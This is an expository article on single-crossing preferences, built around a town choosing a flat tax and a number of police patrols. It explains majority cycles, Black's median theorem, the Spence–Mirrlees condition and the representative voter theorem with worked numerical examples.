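# Single-crossing preferences over a tax and a public good chosen together

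## The problem of choosing a tax and a public good together

A group of people has single-crossing preferences if its members can be ordered, for example by income, so that for any two options, everyone who prefers one comes before everyone who prefers the other. Economists use the property to study taxes, public spending, contracts and elections. It matters for elections because majority decisions can cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Cycles are more likely when a community has to settle two things at once, such as a tax and the service it pays for, than when it has to settle one.

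### The town and its options

Suppose a town funds its police with a yearly tax that is the same for every household. It must choose the tax, t, and the number of daily patrols, g. Policing here is a public good because every resident gets the same level of it, whether they wanted more or less. Together, the two numbers form a policy pair, (t, g), that applies to everyone. The same notation works for a school district, or for a tax set as a percentage of income, although richer households then pay more for the same g.

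The feasible set contains the pairs that the town can afford. If the town has N households and g patrols cost C(g) a year, a pair is feasible when N × t is at least C(g). Each household prefers a lower tax at any given level of policing, and more policing at any given tax, so without this limit the whole town would agree on no tax and unlimited patrols.

These two preferences are enough to rank some pairs the same way for every household. For example, every household prefers ($250, 2) to ($300, 2). If both are available, ($300, 2) is a dominated pair, meaning that another available pair has no higher a tax and no lower a level of the public good, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. Once the dominated pairs are removed, any two remaining pairs are contested pairs, meaning that one has both the higher tax and the higher level of the public good, and households can disagree about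 which is better.

An indifference curve shows how one household trades off the tax against the public good. Suppose the tax is on the horizontal axis, patrols are on the vertical axis, and a household values each patrol at $110. Starting from ($200, 2), a $55 tax increase leaves the household worse off unless it also gets at least half a patrol more. The pairs it finds exactly as good as ($200, 2) form an upward-sloping curve, with better pairs above and to the left. In *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains*, Goswami (2024) studies preferences of the same shape in a setting where a buyer pays t for a probability q of winning an object.

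If a household's satisfaction is θg − t, where θ is the dollar value it places on a patrol, its indifference curves are straight lines with slope 1/θ. Households with a higher θ have flatter curves, since a smaller increase in policing makes up for each extra dollar of tax. Here θ is the household's type, the trait by which people's preferences are ordered. Two curves of the same household never meet, but curves of different households can, and the single-crossing condition limits how often they do.

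### Majority voting and its cycles

The majority relation compares options two at a time and places a above b if more voters prefer a to b than b to a. An option that no other available option beats in such a vote is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect one whenever it exists. The standard example with no Condorcet winner, which opens the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022), has three voters and three options. One voter ranks the options a, b, c from best to worst, another ranks them b, c, a, and the last ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority relation forms a voting cycle even though each voter's ranking is coherent.

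When majority preferences form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. If the group first votes on a against b and then puts the winner against c, the result is c. If it starts with b against c, the result is a, and if it starts with c against a, the result is b.

Taxes and patrols can produce this pattern. Suppose the town's present police station can support one patrol. A second patrol requires a bigger station, which can house four patrols at little extra cost. The council proposes three plans, and the table gives each household's value for the patrols minus its tax.

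| Household | Plan A ($100, 1 patrol) | Plan B ($300, 2 patrols) | Plan C ($400, 4 patrols) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: $30 a patrol | −$70 | −$240 | −$280 | A, B, C |
| Middle: $110 a patrol | $10 | −$80 | $40 | C, A, B |
| High: $300 a patrol | $200 | $300 | $800 | C, B, A |
| Edge: $50 for one patrol, $500 for two, $550 for four | −$50 | $200 | $150 | B, C, A |

The Edge household lives on the outskirts, which only a second patrol would reach. If Low, Middle and Edge vote, the result is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. If High votes in place of Edge, C beats both other plans and is the Condorcet winner.

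All four households prefer lower taxes and more policing, so these preferences alone do not rule out cycles. Low, Middle and High rank in the same order by how much they would pay for extra patrols, whatever the starting number and the increase. The problem is that Edge has no fixed place in this ranking. It would pay $450 to go from one patrol to two, which is more than High would pay, but only $50 to go from two to four, which is less than Low would pay.

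### Black's median result and why pairs fall outside it

The best-known protection against cycles is single-peakedness, which restricts each voter's ranking separately. Preferences over options on a line are single-peaked if each voter has a best point and, on either side of it, likes options less the further away they are. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be odd if that politician ranked 70% second and 40% third.

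The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a Condorcet winner always exists under this restriction. Suppose five voters have favourite tax rates of 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 45%. The median favourite is 20%. The voters who favour 20%, 30% and 45% all prefer 20% to any lower rate, because the lower rate is further below their favourite. Similarly, the voters who favour 10%, 15% and 20% all prefer 20% to any higher rate. So 20% gets at least three of the five votes against any other rate. With an even number of voters there are two middle favourites, and neither can lose to any other rate, although they may tie.

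The argument requires the options to lie on a line, so that every rival is either to the left or to the right of the median and at least half the voters are sure to prefer the median. Policy pairs lie in a plane, where a rival can differ in two respects at once. Elkind and colleagues draw three voters and three options as points in a plane, let each voter prefer whichever option is nearer, and obtain the standard cycle. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, note that Black's conclusion fails once candidates differ in more than one dimension. They recover a weaker result for that case, which is that under certain conditions on the electorate, no rival can gather the 64% majority needed to displace the mean voter's favourite. Older theorems on the instability of voting in many dimensions reach even more negative conclusions.

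Once the dominated pairs are removed, the pairs that the budget allows can be ordered so that each step up brings a higher tax and a higher level of the public good. Black's result also requires every voter to have a single peak along this order, which depends on costs. Suppose each further patrol costs at least as much as the one before, and each household values it no more than the one before. Then the household's net benefit v(g) − C(g)/N, where v(g) is its value for g patrols, cannot fall and then rise again. Apart from possible ties, preferences are therefore single-peaked along the order, and the median argument holds.

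The bigger police station breaks this pattern, since the second patrol is expensive and the next two are cheap. Middle ranks C first, A second and B last, so its ranking dips at B, the middle plan, and then rises again. Rearranging the three plans would not help. As Elkind and colleagues point out, when rankings are single-peaked on a line, only an option at one of the two ends can come last in anyone's ranking. Low puts C last, Middle puts B last and High puts A last, so all three plans would have to be at an end.

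Yet Low, Middle and High still produce a Condorcet winner, plan C, which is also Middle's favourite. Single-peakedness is therefore sufficient for a stable majority choice but not necessary. Here the stability comes from the order of the households, whatever the order of the plans. Saporiti and Tohmé argue in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule* that an order of people is often more natural to assume, because people can readily be ordered by income, productivity or ideology in situations where policies are harder to order.

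### Votes that people have reason to misreport

A Condorcet winner is of limited use if voters do not reveal their preferences. In the earlier example of Low, Middle and Edge, suppose the town votes on A against B, then on the winner against C. If everyone votes honestly, A wins the first round and C the second, which is the worst result for Low. But Low can vote for B in the first round, although it prefers A. B then beats A, and afterwards beats C, with the votes of Low and Edge, so Low gets its second choice instead of its third.

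A voting rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. The philosopher Allan Gibbard in 1973 and the economist Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that, when at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, every strategy-proof rule that picks a single winner is a dictatorship. In a dictatorship, the same voter's favourite always wins.

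The theorem relies heavily on allowing voters to have any ranking at all. It doesn't apply to single-peaked preferences because they exclude some rankings, and choosing the median of the reported best points is then strategy-proof. Single-crossing preferences instead exclude certain combinations of rankings across the electorate, so defining which misreports are permissible takes more care.

### Where the condition came from

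Single-crossing entered economics through problems of hidden information, several years before anyone applied it to elections. Mirrlees (1971), in *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, asked what income tax a government should set if it can observe people's earnings but not their skill. In his model a person of skill n who works for time y supplies labour z = ny, which stands for earnings before tax, and consumes an amount x. All have the same utility function u(x, y). Write u₁ for the gain in utility from a little more consumption and u₂, which is negative, for the effect of a little more work. Mirrlees assumed that

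V(x, y) = −y u₂/u₁

rises with y. In words, the more a person already works, the more extra consumption it takes to make up for a further one per cent of work.

With earnings on the horizontal axis and consumption on the vertical, the slope of a person's indifference curve is −u₂/(n u₁), which equals V(x, z/n)/z. A more skilled person reaches the same earnings with less work, so V is smaller and the curve is flatter. Wherever the curves of two people with different skills meet, the less skilled person's curve is steeper, so the curves cannot meet again. Mirrlees thought that few people's preferences violated the assumption. It implies that, apart from the physical limits on working time, a pattern of earnings can arise under some tax schedule if and only if earnings never fall as skill rises.

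*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses a similar idea in a model of employers who can see applicants' education but not their productivity. Under the heading "A Critical Assumption", Spence assumed that education costs less for more productive people. In his example, y units of education cost y for a group with productivity 1 and y/2 for a group with productivity 2. Employers offer a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. The first group gets no education if 1 > 2 − y*, and the second gets y* units if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any y* between 1 and 2 separates the groups. If both groups faced the same cost, they would make the same choice, and employers could not infer productivity from education. Goswami traces the use of single-crossing in contract design to these two papers and to Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz's 1976 work on insurance.

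Researchers studying voting reached the condition by a different route, while looking for something weaker than single-peaked preferences. In the mid-1970s Thomas Romer, and then Roberts (1977) in *Voting over income tax schedules*, studied majority votes on an income tax with a single constant rate. The proceeds are returned to everyone in equal payments, and people adjust how much they work in response to the tax. Berliant and Boyer (2022) explain in *Politics and Income Taxes* that the problem was difficult because preferences over such schemes need not be single-peaked, but that they are single-crossing, so the median individual's preference decides the outcome. Roberts called this property hierarchical adherence.

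A year later, Grandmont (1978), in *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule*, assumed that if two people rank a pair of options the same way, so does anyone whose characteristics lie between theirs. Rothstein stated the idea without numerical traits in *Order restricted preferences and majority rule* (1990). His condition requires only that voters can be arranged in one order so that, for every two options, the supporters of one all stand to one side of the supporters of the other. In 1991 he added a theorem on the voter in the middle of that order.

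By then economists had several conditions with different names and no settled view of how they were related. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, showed that the earlier order restrictions either imply or are equivalent to one general single-crossing condition, which depends only on how people rank options, not on how strongly they feel. They applied it to redistributive taxation and trade union bargaining. Their results concern choices along one dimension, whereas Mirrlees and Spence had already used indifference curves in two dimensions, with something people want less of on one axis and something they want more of on the other, such as a town's taxes and patrols.

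## How the condition is stated and why it puts people in one order

The Edge household produced a voting cycle because it would pay more than anyone else for a second patrol and less than anyone else for the next two. The single-crossing condition excludes such households by requiring that a household willing to pay more than another for one increase in the public good also be willing to pay more for every other increase. Economists state the condition by comparing policy pairs, comparing the slopes of indifference curves, or counting how often two curves meet.

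### Four packages

Suppose a household of type θ gets utility θ√g − t from the pair (t, g), where θ can be any positive number. The town must choose among four packages: A = (1, 1), B = (3, 4), C = (6, 9) and D = (4, 3).

B dominates D, because it costs less and provides more. Any two of A, B and C are contested. Moving from A to B adds θ to a household's benefit and 2 to its tax, so households with θ above 2 prefer B and those below 2 prefer A. Moving from A to C adds 2θ and costs 5, which puts the cut-off at 2.5. Moving from B to C adds θ and costs 3, so there the cut-off is 3. In general, the type that is indifferent between (t, g) and a larger pair (t′, g′) is

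θ = (t′ − t)/(√g′ − √g).

| Type θ | Ranking of A, B and C |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | A, B, C |
| Between 2 and 2.5 | B, A, C |
| Between 2.5 and 3 | B, C, A |
| Above 3 | C, B, A |

At each cut-off, two packages swap places in the ranking, and they never swap back. Nobody would choose D while B is available, but D is not always ranked last, since types above about 4.1 prefer it to A and types below about 1.6 prefer it to C.

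### Larger and smaller pairs

Under the product order, one pair is larger than another if it is at least as large in both coordinates and larger in at least one. The larger of two contested pairs therefore has both the higher tax and the higher level of the public good. The single-crossing condition is that if some type likes the larger of two contested pairs at least as much as the smaller, then every higher type strictly prefers the larger.

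The condition also implies the converse ordering: if a type weakly prefers the smaller pair, every lower type strictly prefers it. Otherwise, some lower type would weakly prefer the larger pair, and by the condition the first type would strictly prefer the larger pair, which contradicts the assumption.

"Higher" here means more willing to pay, which need not mean richer. Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, gives the example of an income tax that pays for redistribution. If a moderately rich person prefers a high rate to a lower one, a poorer person, who gains more from the redistribution, should prefer it too, so poorer people are the higher types. He also describes an army that would rather give up a lot of territory for a small risk of war than a little territory for a large risk. A weaker army, which expects less from a war, should make the same choice. Here the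 concession corresponds to the tax and peace to the public good, and the weaker army is the higher type.

### Slopes

The slope of a household's indifference curve at a given pair is how much more of the public good the household needs, per unit of extra tax, to accept a slightly higher tax. With utility θ√g − t, the slope is 2√g/θ. At package B this equals 4/θ, so type 2 needs two more units of the public good per unit of extra tax and type 4 needs only one. Under the slope version of the condition, the slope at every pair falls as the type rises. Economists call this the Spence–Mirrlees condition, after the two models of hidden information in which it first appeared.

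This condition implies the version with larger and smaller pairs. Suppose a low type weakly prefers the larger of two contested pairs. Moving up the low type's indifference curve from the smaller pair to the larger pair's tax gives the low type just enough of the public good at each step to make up for the extra tax. A higher type needs less than that, so it gains at every step and strictly prefers the end point to the smaller pair. The larger pair has the same tax as the end point and at least as much of the public good, because the low type weakly prefers it to the smaller pair. The higher type therefore strictly prefers the larger pair to the smaller one.

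With calculus, the argument takes one line. As the tax rises along the low type's curve, the higher type's utility changes at the rate

u_g × (s_low − s_high),

where u_g is the higher type's marginal utility from the public good and s_low and s_high are the two slopes. Both factors are positive. For example, type 2's indifference curve through A also passes through (2, 2.25) and B. Type 2 gets a utility of 1 from all three pairs, while type 4 gets 3, 4 and 5.

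The converse is almost true. If the slope rose with type at some pair, a short enough move from that pair would appeal to the lower type and not to the higher one, so the condition rules this out. But it allows two types to have equal slopes at isolated points. Suppose one household has utility g − t and another has utility g + (g − 1)³ − t. The second gains more than the first from every increase in g, so the condition holds, but both indifference curves have a slope of 1 at g = 1. Edlin and Shannon (1998), in *Strict Monotonicity in Comparative Statics*, therefore treat the strict slope condition as a stronger assumption. They use it to show that a choice strictly increases, whereas the weaker condition implies only that it does not decrease.

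### Curves that meet at most once

Under Goswami's definition, two different preferences satisfy the condition if no indifference curve of one meets an indifference curve of the other at more than one pair. The definition does not use types, slopes or utility functions.

The version of the condition with larger and smaller pairs implies that an indifference curve of a low type and one of a high type meet at most once. Suppose they met at two pairs. Indifference curves slope upwards, so one pair would be larger in both coordinates. The low type would be indifferent between the pairs and so would weakly prefer the larger one. By the condition, the high type would then strictly prefer it. But the high type would also be indifferent, because both pairs lie on the same curve of that type, which is a contradiction.

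The converse is harder to show because the definition doesn't include an order of people, so the order has to be derived from the curves. Suppose households i and j start at the pair (t, g) and the tax rises to t′. If both needed the same amount of the public good to be as well off as before, their curves through (t, g) would meet again at t′, which the definition rules out. So one of them, say j, needs less.

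As the starting pair and the size of the tax increase vary gradually, the amount of the public good each household needs as compensation also changes gradually, because preferences are continuous. For i to become the household that needs less, the two amounts would first have to be equal, and the households' indifference curves would then meet twice, which single crossing rules out. So j needs less than i for every tax increase from every starting pair, provided that some amount of the public good would compensate both households. If i weakly prefers the larger of two contested pairs, that pair offers at least as much of the public good as i needs, and therefore more than j needs, so j strictly prefers it.

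One starting pair and one tax increase are enough to order many households by the amount each would need. The order is the same whichever starting pair is used. Goswami (2024), in *Strategy-proof Selling*, stresses this step, which he proved in 2015 for economies in which people exchange goods. It allows him to derive the order from people's preferences, whereas Saporiti's definition assumes that one exists.

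### Why curves cannot touch

If an indifference curve of one household touches a curve of the other without crossing it, the two households don't satisfy Goswami's definition. Those two curves meet only once, but the definition applies to all the indifference curves of both households, and some of their other curves will meet twice.

In Goswami's example, one household has utility g^(1/3) − t and another has utility g^(2/3) − t, where g is between 0 and 1. At g = 1/8, both value a small increase in g at 4/3 per unit, so their indifference curves through any combination of tax and public good with g = 1/8 touch at that point. If the first household's curve shifts slightly towards lower taxes, the curves no longer meet. If it shifts slightly towards higher taxes, they cross twice, once on each side of g = 1/8. For example, a shift of 1/16 towards higher taxes makes them cross at g = 1/64 and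 g = 27/64.

Both households would therefore pay exactly 1/2 for an increase from 1/64 to 27/64, but they value its two parts differently. For the part up to 1/8, the first household would pay 1/4 and the second 3/16. For the rest, the first would again pay 1/4, but the second would pay 5/16. The first household is keener than the second on the first part but less keen on the rest, and the same pattern left Edge with no fixed place among its neighbours.

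The two households differ only in the exponent, so describing people by one parameter does not guarantee that their preferences have a single order. Equal slopes alone do not violate the condition. For example, the indifference curves for the utilities g − t and g + (g − 1)³ − t have the same slope at g = 1, but they cross there, and no shift makes them meet twice.

### Increasing differences

Many economic models assume increasing differences, a stronger property under which the utility gain from moving to the larger of two contested pairs rises with type. This implies the single-crossing condition, because a gain that is zero or more for one type must be positive for every higher type. Amir and Rietzke (2025) note the same implication in *A Comment on "Monotone Comparative Statics"* for any two decision-makers whose gains can be ranked this way.

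Increasing differences are not necessary for single crossing, because they depend on the scale of each household's utility. In the example of the four packages, dividing the utility of type θ by θ² changes no household's ranking, so the single-crossing condition still holds. But the gain from moving from A to B becomes 1/θ − 2/θ², which is 0 for type 2, 0.125 for type 4 and about 0.094 for type 8. The gain rises and then falls, although every type above 2 still prefers B to A.

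The stronger assumption is useful when utilities have to be added up. Quah and Strulovici point out in *Aggregating the single crossing property* that the sum of two functions that satisfy the single-crossing property need not satisfy it. Suppose next year is equally likely to bring a lot of crime or very little. If there is a lot, the larger of two policy pairs gives a low type a gain of 5 and a high type a gain of 1. If there is little, it gives them losses of 4 and 2. The condition holds in each case alone, since both types prefer the larger pair when there is a lot of crime and the smaller pair when there is little. But on average the low type gains 0.5 from the larger pair and the high type loses 0.5, which reverses their order. This could not happen if utilities had increasing differences in both cases.

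### One cut-off for each comparison

Two policy pairs are contested unless everyone prefers the same one. When they are contested, the types that prefer the smaller pair all come before the types that prefer the larger one, and at most one type, between these two groups, is indifferent. Every comparison therefore splits the types at no more than one point.

Where the types split depends on which two pairs are compared, but the order of the types stays the same. Saporiti identifies this fixed order as the common feature of the conditions that Roberts, Grandmont and Rothstein proposed. Some of these conditions allow a whole range of types to be indifferent, which produces three groups, while the strict condition leaves only a single indifferent type between two groups.

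The splits also limit how many different rankings a community can contain. With m options there are m(m − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons. If each comparison has one cut-off, the cut-offs divide the line of types into at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 intervals, and everyone within an interval has the same ranking. Packages A, B and C produce four rankings, the maximum for three options. With ten options, the maximum is 46 of the more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Saporiti compares this with single-peakedness, which allows 2^(m−1) rankings for a given order of the options, or 512 when there are ten.

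Single-peakedness does not imply single crossing. In another of Saporiti's examples, four options lie on a line in the order w, x, y, z. From best to worst, the first voter ranks them x, y, z, w; the second ranks them z, y, x, w; and the third ranks them y, x, w, z. Each ranking is single-peaked. But only the first voter prefers x to y, only the second prefers z to y, and only the third prefers w to z. Single crossing requires an order of the voters in which each pair of options divides them at most once, so a voter who disagrees with both of the others about some pair cannot be in the middle. This rules out all three voters, so no such order exists.

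### Best choices rise with type

Once the dominated pairs are removed from a feasible set, any two that remain are contested, so one has both a higher tax and more of the public good than the other. The remaining pairs therefore form a chain, a set in which any two members are comparable. This requires assuming only that everyone wants lower taxes and more of the public good.

The single-crossing condition orders households' favourites along the chain by type. Let x be a best choice for a low type and y a best choice for a higher type from the same feasible set. Neither is dominated, so they are either the same pair or contested. Suppose x were the larger pair. The low type weakly prefers x to y because x is one of its best choices. The condition then implies that the higher type strictly prefers x to y, so y cannot be one of its best choices. Therefore y either equals x or is larger in both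 coordinates.

From the four packages, types below 2 choose A, types between 2 and 3 choose B, and types above 3 choose C. Type 2 is indifferent between A and B, and type 3 between B and C. Ties like these do not affect the result, because the proof applies to every best choice of the two types.

The feasible set also does not have to be convex (a convex set contains every mixture of any two of its members). It only has to contain a best choice for each type. Suppose a cost overrun raises the tax for package B from 3 to 4. The cut-off between A and B rises to 3, the cut-off between B and C falls to 2, and the cut-off between A and C stays at 2.5. Types between 2 and 3 now rank B last, so their preferences dip in the middle of the chain. Nobody chooses B any more, and the best choice jumps from A to C at type 2.5, but the best choice still never falls as the type rises.

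The types who choose a given pair therefore form an unbroken interval, apart from possible ties at its ends. If types 2.2 and 2.8 both choose B, type 2.5 must choose a pair no smaller and no larger than B, which is B itself. For this reason, Kartik and Kleiner (2025) describe the Spence–Mirrlees property as roughly equivalent to "interval choice".

The result compares households that face the same options and does not predict how one household's choice changes when the options change. If patrols became cheaper, for instance, a household might want more of them at a lower tax than before.

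### When the types fill a line

A town has a finite number of households, and its order of types may have large gaps. Goswami studies sets of preferences without gaps. He calls a single-crossing set rich if, for any two contested pairs, some preference in the set is indifferent between them. The set of preferences θ√g − t with θ > 0 is rich, because the cut-off formula gives a positive θ for any two contested pairs.

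Goswami proves that every rich single-crossing set has the same order as the real line. The proof uses a quarter circle with a radius below 1 around the pair (0, 0), inside the region where taxes and public goods are positive. Every household is worse off at the end on the tax axis than at (0, 0), and better off at the end on the public-good axis. So each household's indifference curve through (0, 0) crosses the arc exactly once between the ends. The curves of two different preferences cannot cross the arc at the same point, because they already meet at (0, 0). Richness ensures that every point between the ends of the arc lies on one of these curves.

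Each preference has its own point on the arc, and the tax at that point identifies the preference. Higher types have flatter curves, which meet the arc at a higher tax. These taxes fill an open interval, which can be stretched into the whole real line without changing their order.

A rich set is also as large as a single-crossing set can be. If someone adds a new preference, the set already contains a preference that is indifferent between any two pairs on one of the new preference's indifference curves. The curves of the old and new preferences therefore meet twice, which violates single-crossing.

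The proof does not use a utility function, so Goswami argues that preferences can have a single order without a single parameter. One of his examples combines the utilities θ√g − t², for θ up to 2, with 2√g − αt², for α up to 1. The slopes of the indifference curves are 4t√g/θ in the first group and 2αt√g in the second. The two slopes are equal only if θ = 2 and α = 1, which makes the two utilities identical, so the combined set satisfies the condition.

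However, this example effectively has only one parameter. Dividing 2√g − αt² by α gives (2/α)√g − t², which ranks all pairs the same way, so 2/α can replace θ. The three-parameter version in *Strategy-proof Selling* reduces to one parameter in the same way.

Goswami has a better example, which joins two kinds of curve at a fixed level of the public good, g. Above that level, a household values the good at a large constant times g^δ, where δ is between 1/4 and 1/3. Below it, the value is g times a factor that rises with δ from 1/8 to 1/2. If the join is above e⁻³, or about 0.05, a higher δ makes the curves flatter on both sides of the join. All the preferences fall into one order, even though different formulas apply at low and high levels of g. The example also shows that power functions like those whose curves touched can satisfy the condition if the exponents and the levels of g are suitably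 limited.

### Writing the tax as income kept

The version of the condition that uses larger and smaller pairs depends on how the policies are written. Suppose the tax is a share t of income, and we replace it with the share the household keeps, k = 1 − t. Households now want more of both k and g. If they disagree about two pairs (k, g), one pair must have the higher k and the other the higher g, so the product order can compare only pairs on which all households agree.

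Every household, including Edge, would satisfy the original wording if it were applied to these new pairs, because everyone prefers the larger pair, so the condition would not determine their order. The correct translation is that if some type weakly prefers the pair with less income kept and more of the public good, every higher type strictly prefers it. The indifference curves now slope downwards, and higher types need less of the public good for each unit of income they give up. Goswami's definition needs no translation, since replacing t with 1 − t does not change how often two curves meet.

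### The general theory of rising choices

*Monotone Comparative Statics* (Milgrom and Shannon, 1994) studies when the solution of an optimisation problem rises with a parameter. If the solution has many components, such as the prices and outputs of a firm with several products, single crossing is not enough to guarantee this. The theorem, as Amir and Rietzke restate it, also requires the utility function to be quasi-supermodular and the feasible sets to have a particular shape.

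Suppose a town with a fixed tax decides whether to add patrols and whether to add street lights. A low type gets a net benefit of 2 from lights alone, 1 from patrols alone and −1 from both. A high type gets 2, 3 and 1 from the same options. Each type gets 0 if the town adds neither. Whenever the low type weakly prefers adding something to an option over leaving that option as it is, the high type strictly prefers adding it, so the single-crossing condition holds. But the low type's best choice is lights alone and the high type's is patrols alone, so the higher type wants more patrols and fewer lights.

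The reason is that patrols and lights are substitutes. Both types gain from adding patrols when there are no lights, but lose from adding them when there are. Quasi-supermodularity rules out this pattern. For any two options x and y, the join has the higher value of each component and the meet has the lower. The property requires that if x is at least as good as the meet, the join is at least as good as y, and that if x is better than the meet, the join is better than y. Amir and Rietzke explain that a higher type has a direct reason to raise each component, and that quasi-supermodularity ensures the increases reinforce each other.

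The shape of the feasible set matters because a budget can force people to trade one component for another. Suppose the town can afford either one patrol or two lights. Every household values each light at 1, but a low type values the patrol at 1 and a high type values it at 3. The low type chooses the lights and the high type chooses the patrol, although the two services are not substitutes in anyone's preferences. Milgrom and Shannon's theorem therefore applies to sublattices, which are sets that contain the join and the meet of any two members. The town's feasible set is not a sublattice because it lacks both the join, "one patrol and two lights", and the meet, "no patrol and no lights".

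Later work has relaxed both requirements. Amir and Rietzke show that comparing two decision-makers requires only one quasi-supermodular function that lies between their objectives in the single-crossing order. Che, Kim and Kojima (2019), in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices*, replace the lattice with a weaker structure in which two options can have several minimal upper bounds instead of a single join. This is important for lotteries over options with more than one component, which generally do not form a lattice.

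The choice of a tax and a public good avoids these complications. Quasi-supermodularity holds automatically, because more of the public good is better at every tax and a higher tax is worse at every level of the public good. The feasible set can have any shape, because removing the dominated pairs leaves a chain. For example, the four packages do not form a sublattice of the plane, because the join of B and D, (4, 4), and their meet, (3, 3), are not available. Once the dominated package D is removed, the join of any two packages is the larger one and their meet is the smaller one.

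Shannon and Milgrom's theorem also has a converse. If a higher type's best choices are never lower than a lower type's, whatever the feasible set, then their preferences must satisfy a weak form of single crossing, which allows both types to be indifferent between the same two options. For taxes and public goods, feasible sets with two contested pairs are enough to prove this. If the lower type strictly preferred the larger pair and the higher type did not, the smaller pair would be among the higher type's best choices, while the lower type would choose only the larger one.

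## What the condition proves about majority voting

If a community's preferences satisfy the single-crossing condition, a majority vote between two policy pairs selects the one the median type prefers. Suppose the town with the four packages A = (1, 1), B = (3, 4), C = (6, 9) and D = (4, 3) has five households, of types 1, 1.5, 2.6, 3.5 and 4, each with utility θ√g − t. The median type, 2.6, gets 2.2 from B, 1.8 from C and 1.6 from A, so it ranks them B, C, A.

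| Vote | For the winner | For the loser | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 2.6, 3.5, 4 | 1, 1.5 | B wins 3–2 |
| B against C | 1, 1.5, 2.6 | 3.5, 4 | B wins 3–2 |
| A against C | 2.6, 3.5, 4 | 1, 1.5 | C wins 3–2 |

The majority also ranks the packages in the order B, C, A. Type 2.6 is the only household on the winning side in every vote. It votes with the higher types against A and with the lower types against C. The majority and type 2.6 also both rank the dominated package D last. D loses to A and B unanimously and to C by three votes to two, and it gives type 2.6 a utility of about 0.5.

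### The representative voter theorem

Suppose there are 2k − 1 voters and no two have the same type. The median type then has k − 1 voters on each side. The theorem is that the majority relation ranks any two policy pairs exactly as the median type does.

To prove it, take any two pairs. If they are not contested, everyone prefers the same one, including the median type. If they are contested, one is larger, and there are three cases:

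- The median type strictly prefers the larger pair. By the single-crossing condition, all k − 1 higher types do too, so the larger pair gets at least k of the 2k − 1 votes.
- The median type strictly prefers the smaller pair. All k − 1 lower types then do too, and the smaller pair wins.
- The median type is indifferent. The higher types vote for the larger pair and the lower types for the smaller one, so the vote is tied at k − 1 each.

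The majority relation is therefore the same as the median type's ranking, so it cannot cycle. In any feasible set, the median type's best pair is a Condorcet winner, and it beats every other pair if it is the only best one. If people vote honestly, the order of the votes no longer matters either, and the town ends up with B whichever two packages it votes on first.

In *Representative Voter Theorems*, Rothstein (1991) used the term "representative voter" for someone whose preferences predict majority votes in this way. Whether a voter is representative depends on everyone else's type, so such a voter is not a dictator. If households of types 5 and 6 replaced those of types 1 and 1.5, type 4 would become the median, and type 2.6 would lose the vote between B and C.

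### Shared types and even numbers

When several voters share the median type, the majority can break a tie in that type's ranking. Suppose five households have types 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4. Type 2 is the median and is indifferent between A and B, but A beats B by two votes to one because both type 2 households abstain. Demange (2011), in *Majority relation and median representative ordering*, gives an example of the same form. Under the single-crossing condition, the majority breaks all such ties in the same direction, towards smaller pairs if more voters are below the median type than above it, and towards larger pairs if more are above. The majority relation therefore remains transitive. In the five-household example, A is a Condorcet winner and B is not, although both are best for type 2.

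If the condition were weaker and let higher types be indifferent, a majority could vote against the median type's preference. Suppose two low types prefer A to B, the median type strictly prefers B, and two high types are indifferent. A wins by two votes to one. The single-crossing condition rules this out because if the median type prefers the larger pair, here B, every higher type must strictly prefer it. According to Saporiti and Tohmé, Gans and Smart used the strict version of the condition to extend Rothstein's result to voters who may be indifferent.

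With an even number of voters, there are two median voters. As Elkind and colleagues explain, one option beats another exactly when both medians prefer it, and the two options tie when the medians disagree. Each median's favourite is therefore a Condorcet winner. If type 1 leaves the original town, the medians are types 2.6 and 3.5, so B and C tie and both beat A.

Ties give whoever runs the votes back some influence. Suppose the voters are types 1, 1.5, 2.6 and 3.5. A ties with both B and C, but B beats C by three votes to one. A chair with a casting vote can put A against B and break the tie for A, then put A against C and break the tie for C. The town ends up with C, which loses to B and is neither median's favourite. There is still no cycle of strict majorities, but ties are no longer transitive.

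### What the theorem adds to single-peakedness

Unlike Black's argument, the proof above does not require the options to lie on a line or preferences to be single-peaked. Demange stresses that conditions of this kind restrict how people differ, not the set of options, so the options can have any number of dimensions.

The result also does not require the feasible set to have a particular shape. After the cost overrun raises the tax for B to 4, each of the three packages is someone's last choice, so the town's preferences are not single-peaked. Yet type 2.6 now ranks the packages C, A, B, and the majority ranks them the same way, by three votes to two in each comparison.

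The single-peaked rankings in Saporiti's earlier example violate single crossing, however, so it is not simply a weaker assumption than single-peakedness. The table shows those rankings, with names added, beside another of his examples, which is single-crossing but not single-peaked.

| | Single-crossing but not single-peaked | Single-peaked but not single-crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | x, y, z | x, y, z, w |
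| Ben | x, z, y | y, x, w, z |
| Cleo | z, y, x | z, y, x, w |
| Majority | x, z, y | y, x, z, w |

Each of the three options comes last in someone's ranking, so the preferences are not single-peaked. But with the voters in the order Ana, Ben, Cleo, support switches at most once between any two options, and majority votes between pairs rank the options as Ben does.

Ben's favourite, y, is the median favourite along the line w, x, y, z, and it beats every other option, as Black's result predicts. But no voter's ranking matches the majority's. If x and y become unavailable, Ben prefers w to z, but Ana and Cleo prefer z and outvote him.

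Saporiti and Tohmé obtain the same three rankings from single-peaked preferences over all the points between 0 and 1. When every point is available, Cleo's favourite is the median, and it wins. When only the four options are available, her favourite among them, z, loses to Ben's. Single-peakedness still guarantees a Condorcet winner on the shorter agenda, but the decisive voter has changed. Under single crossing the same voter is decisive on every agenda, so an economist can predict the effect of a new restriction from that voter's preferences alone.

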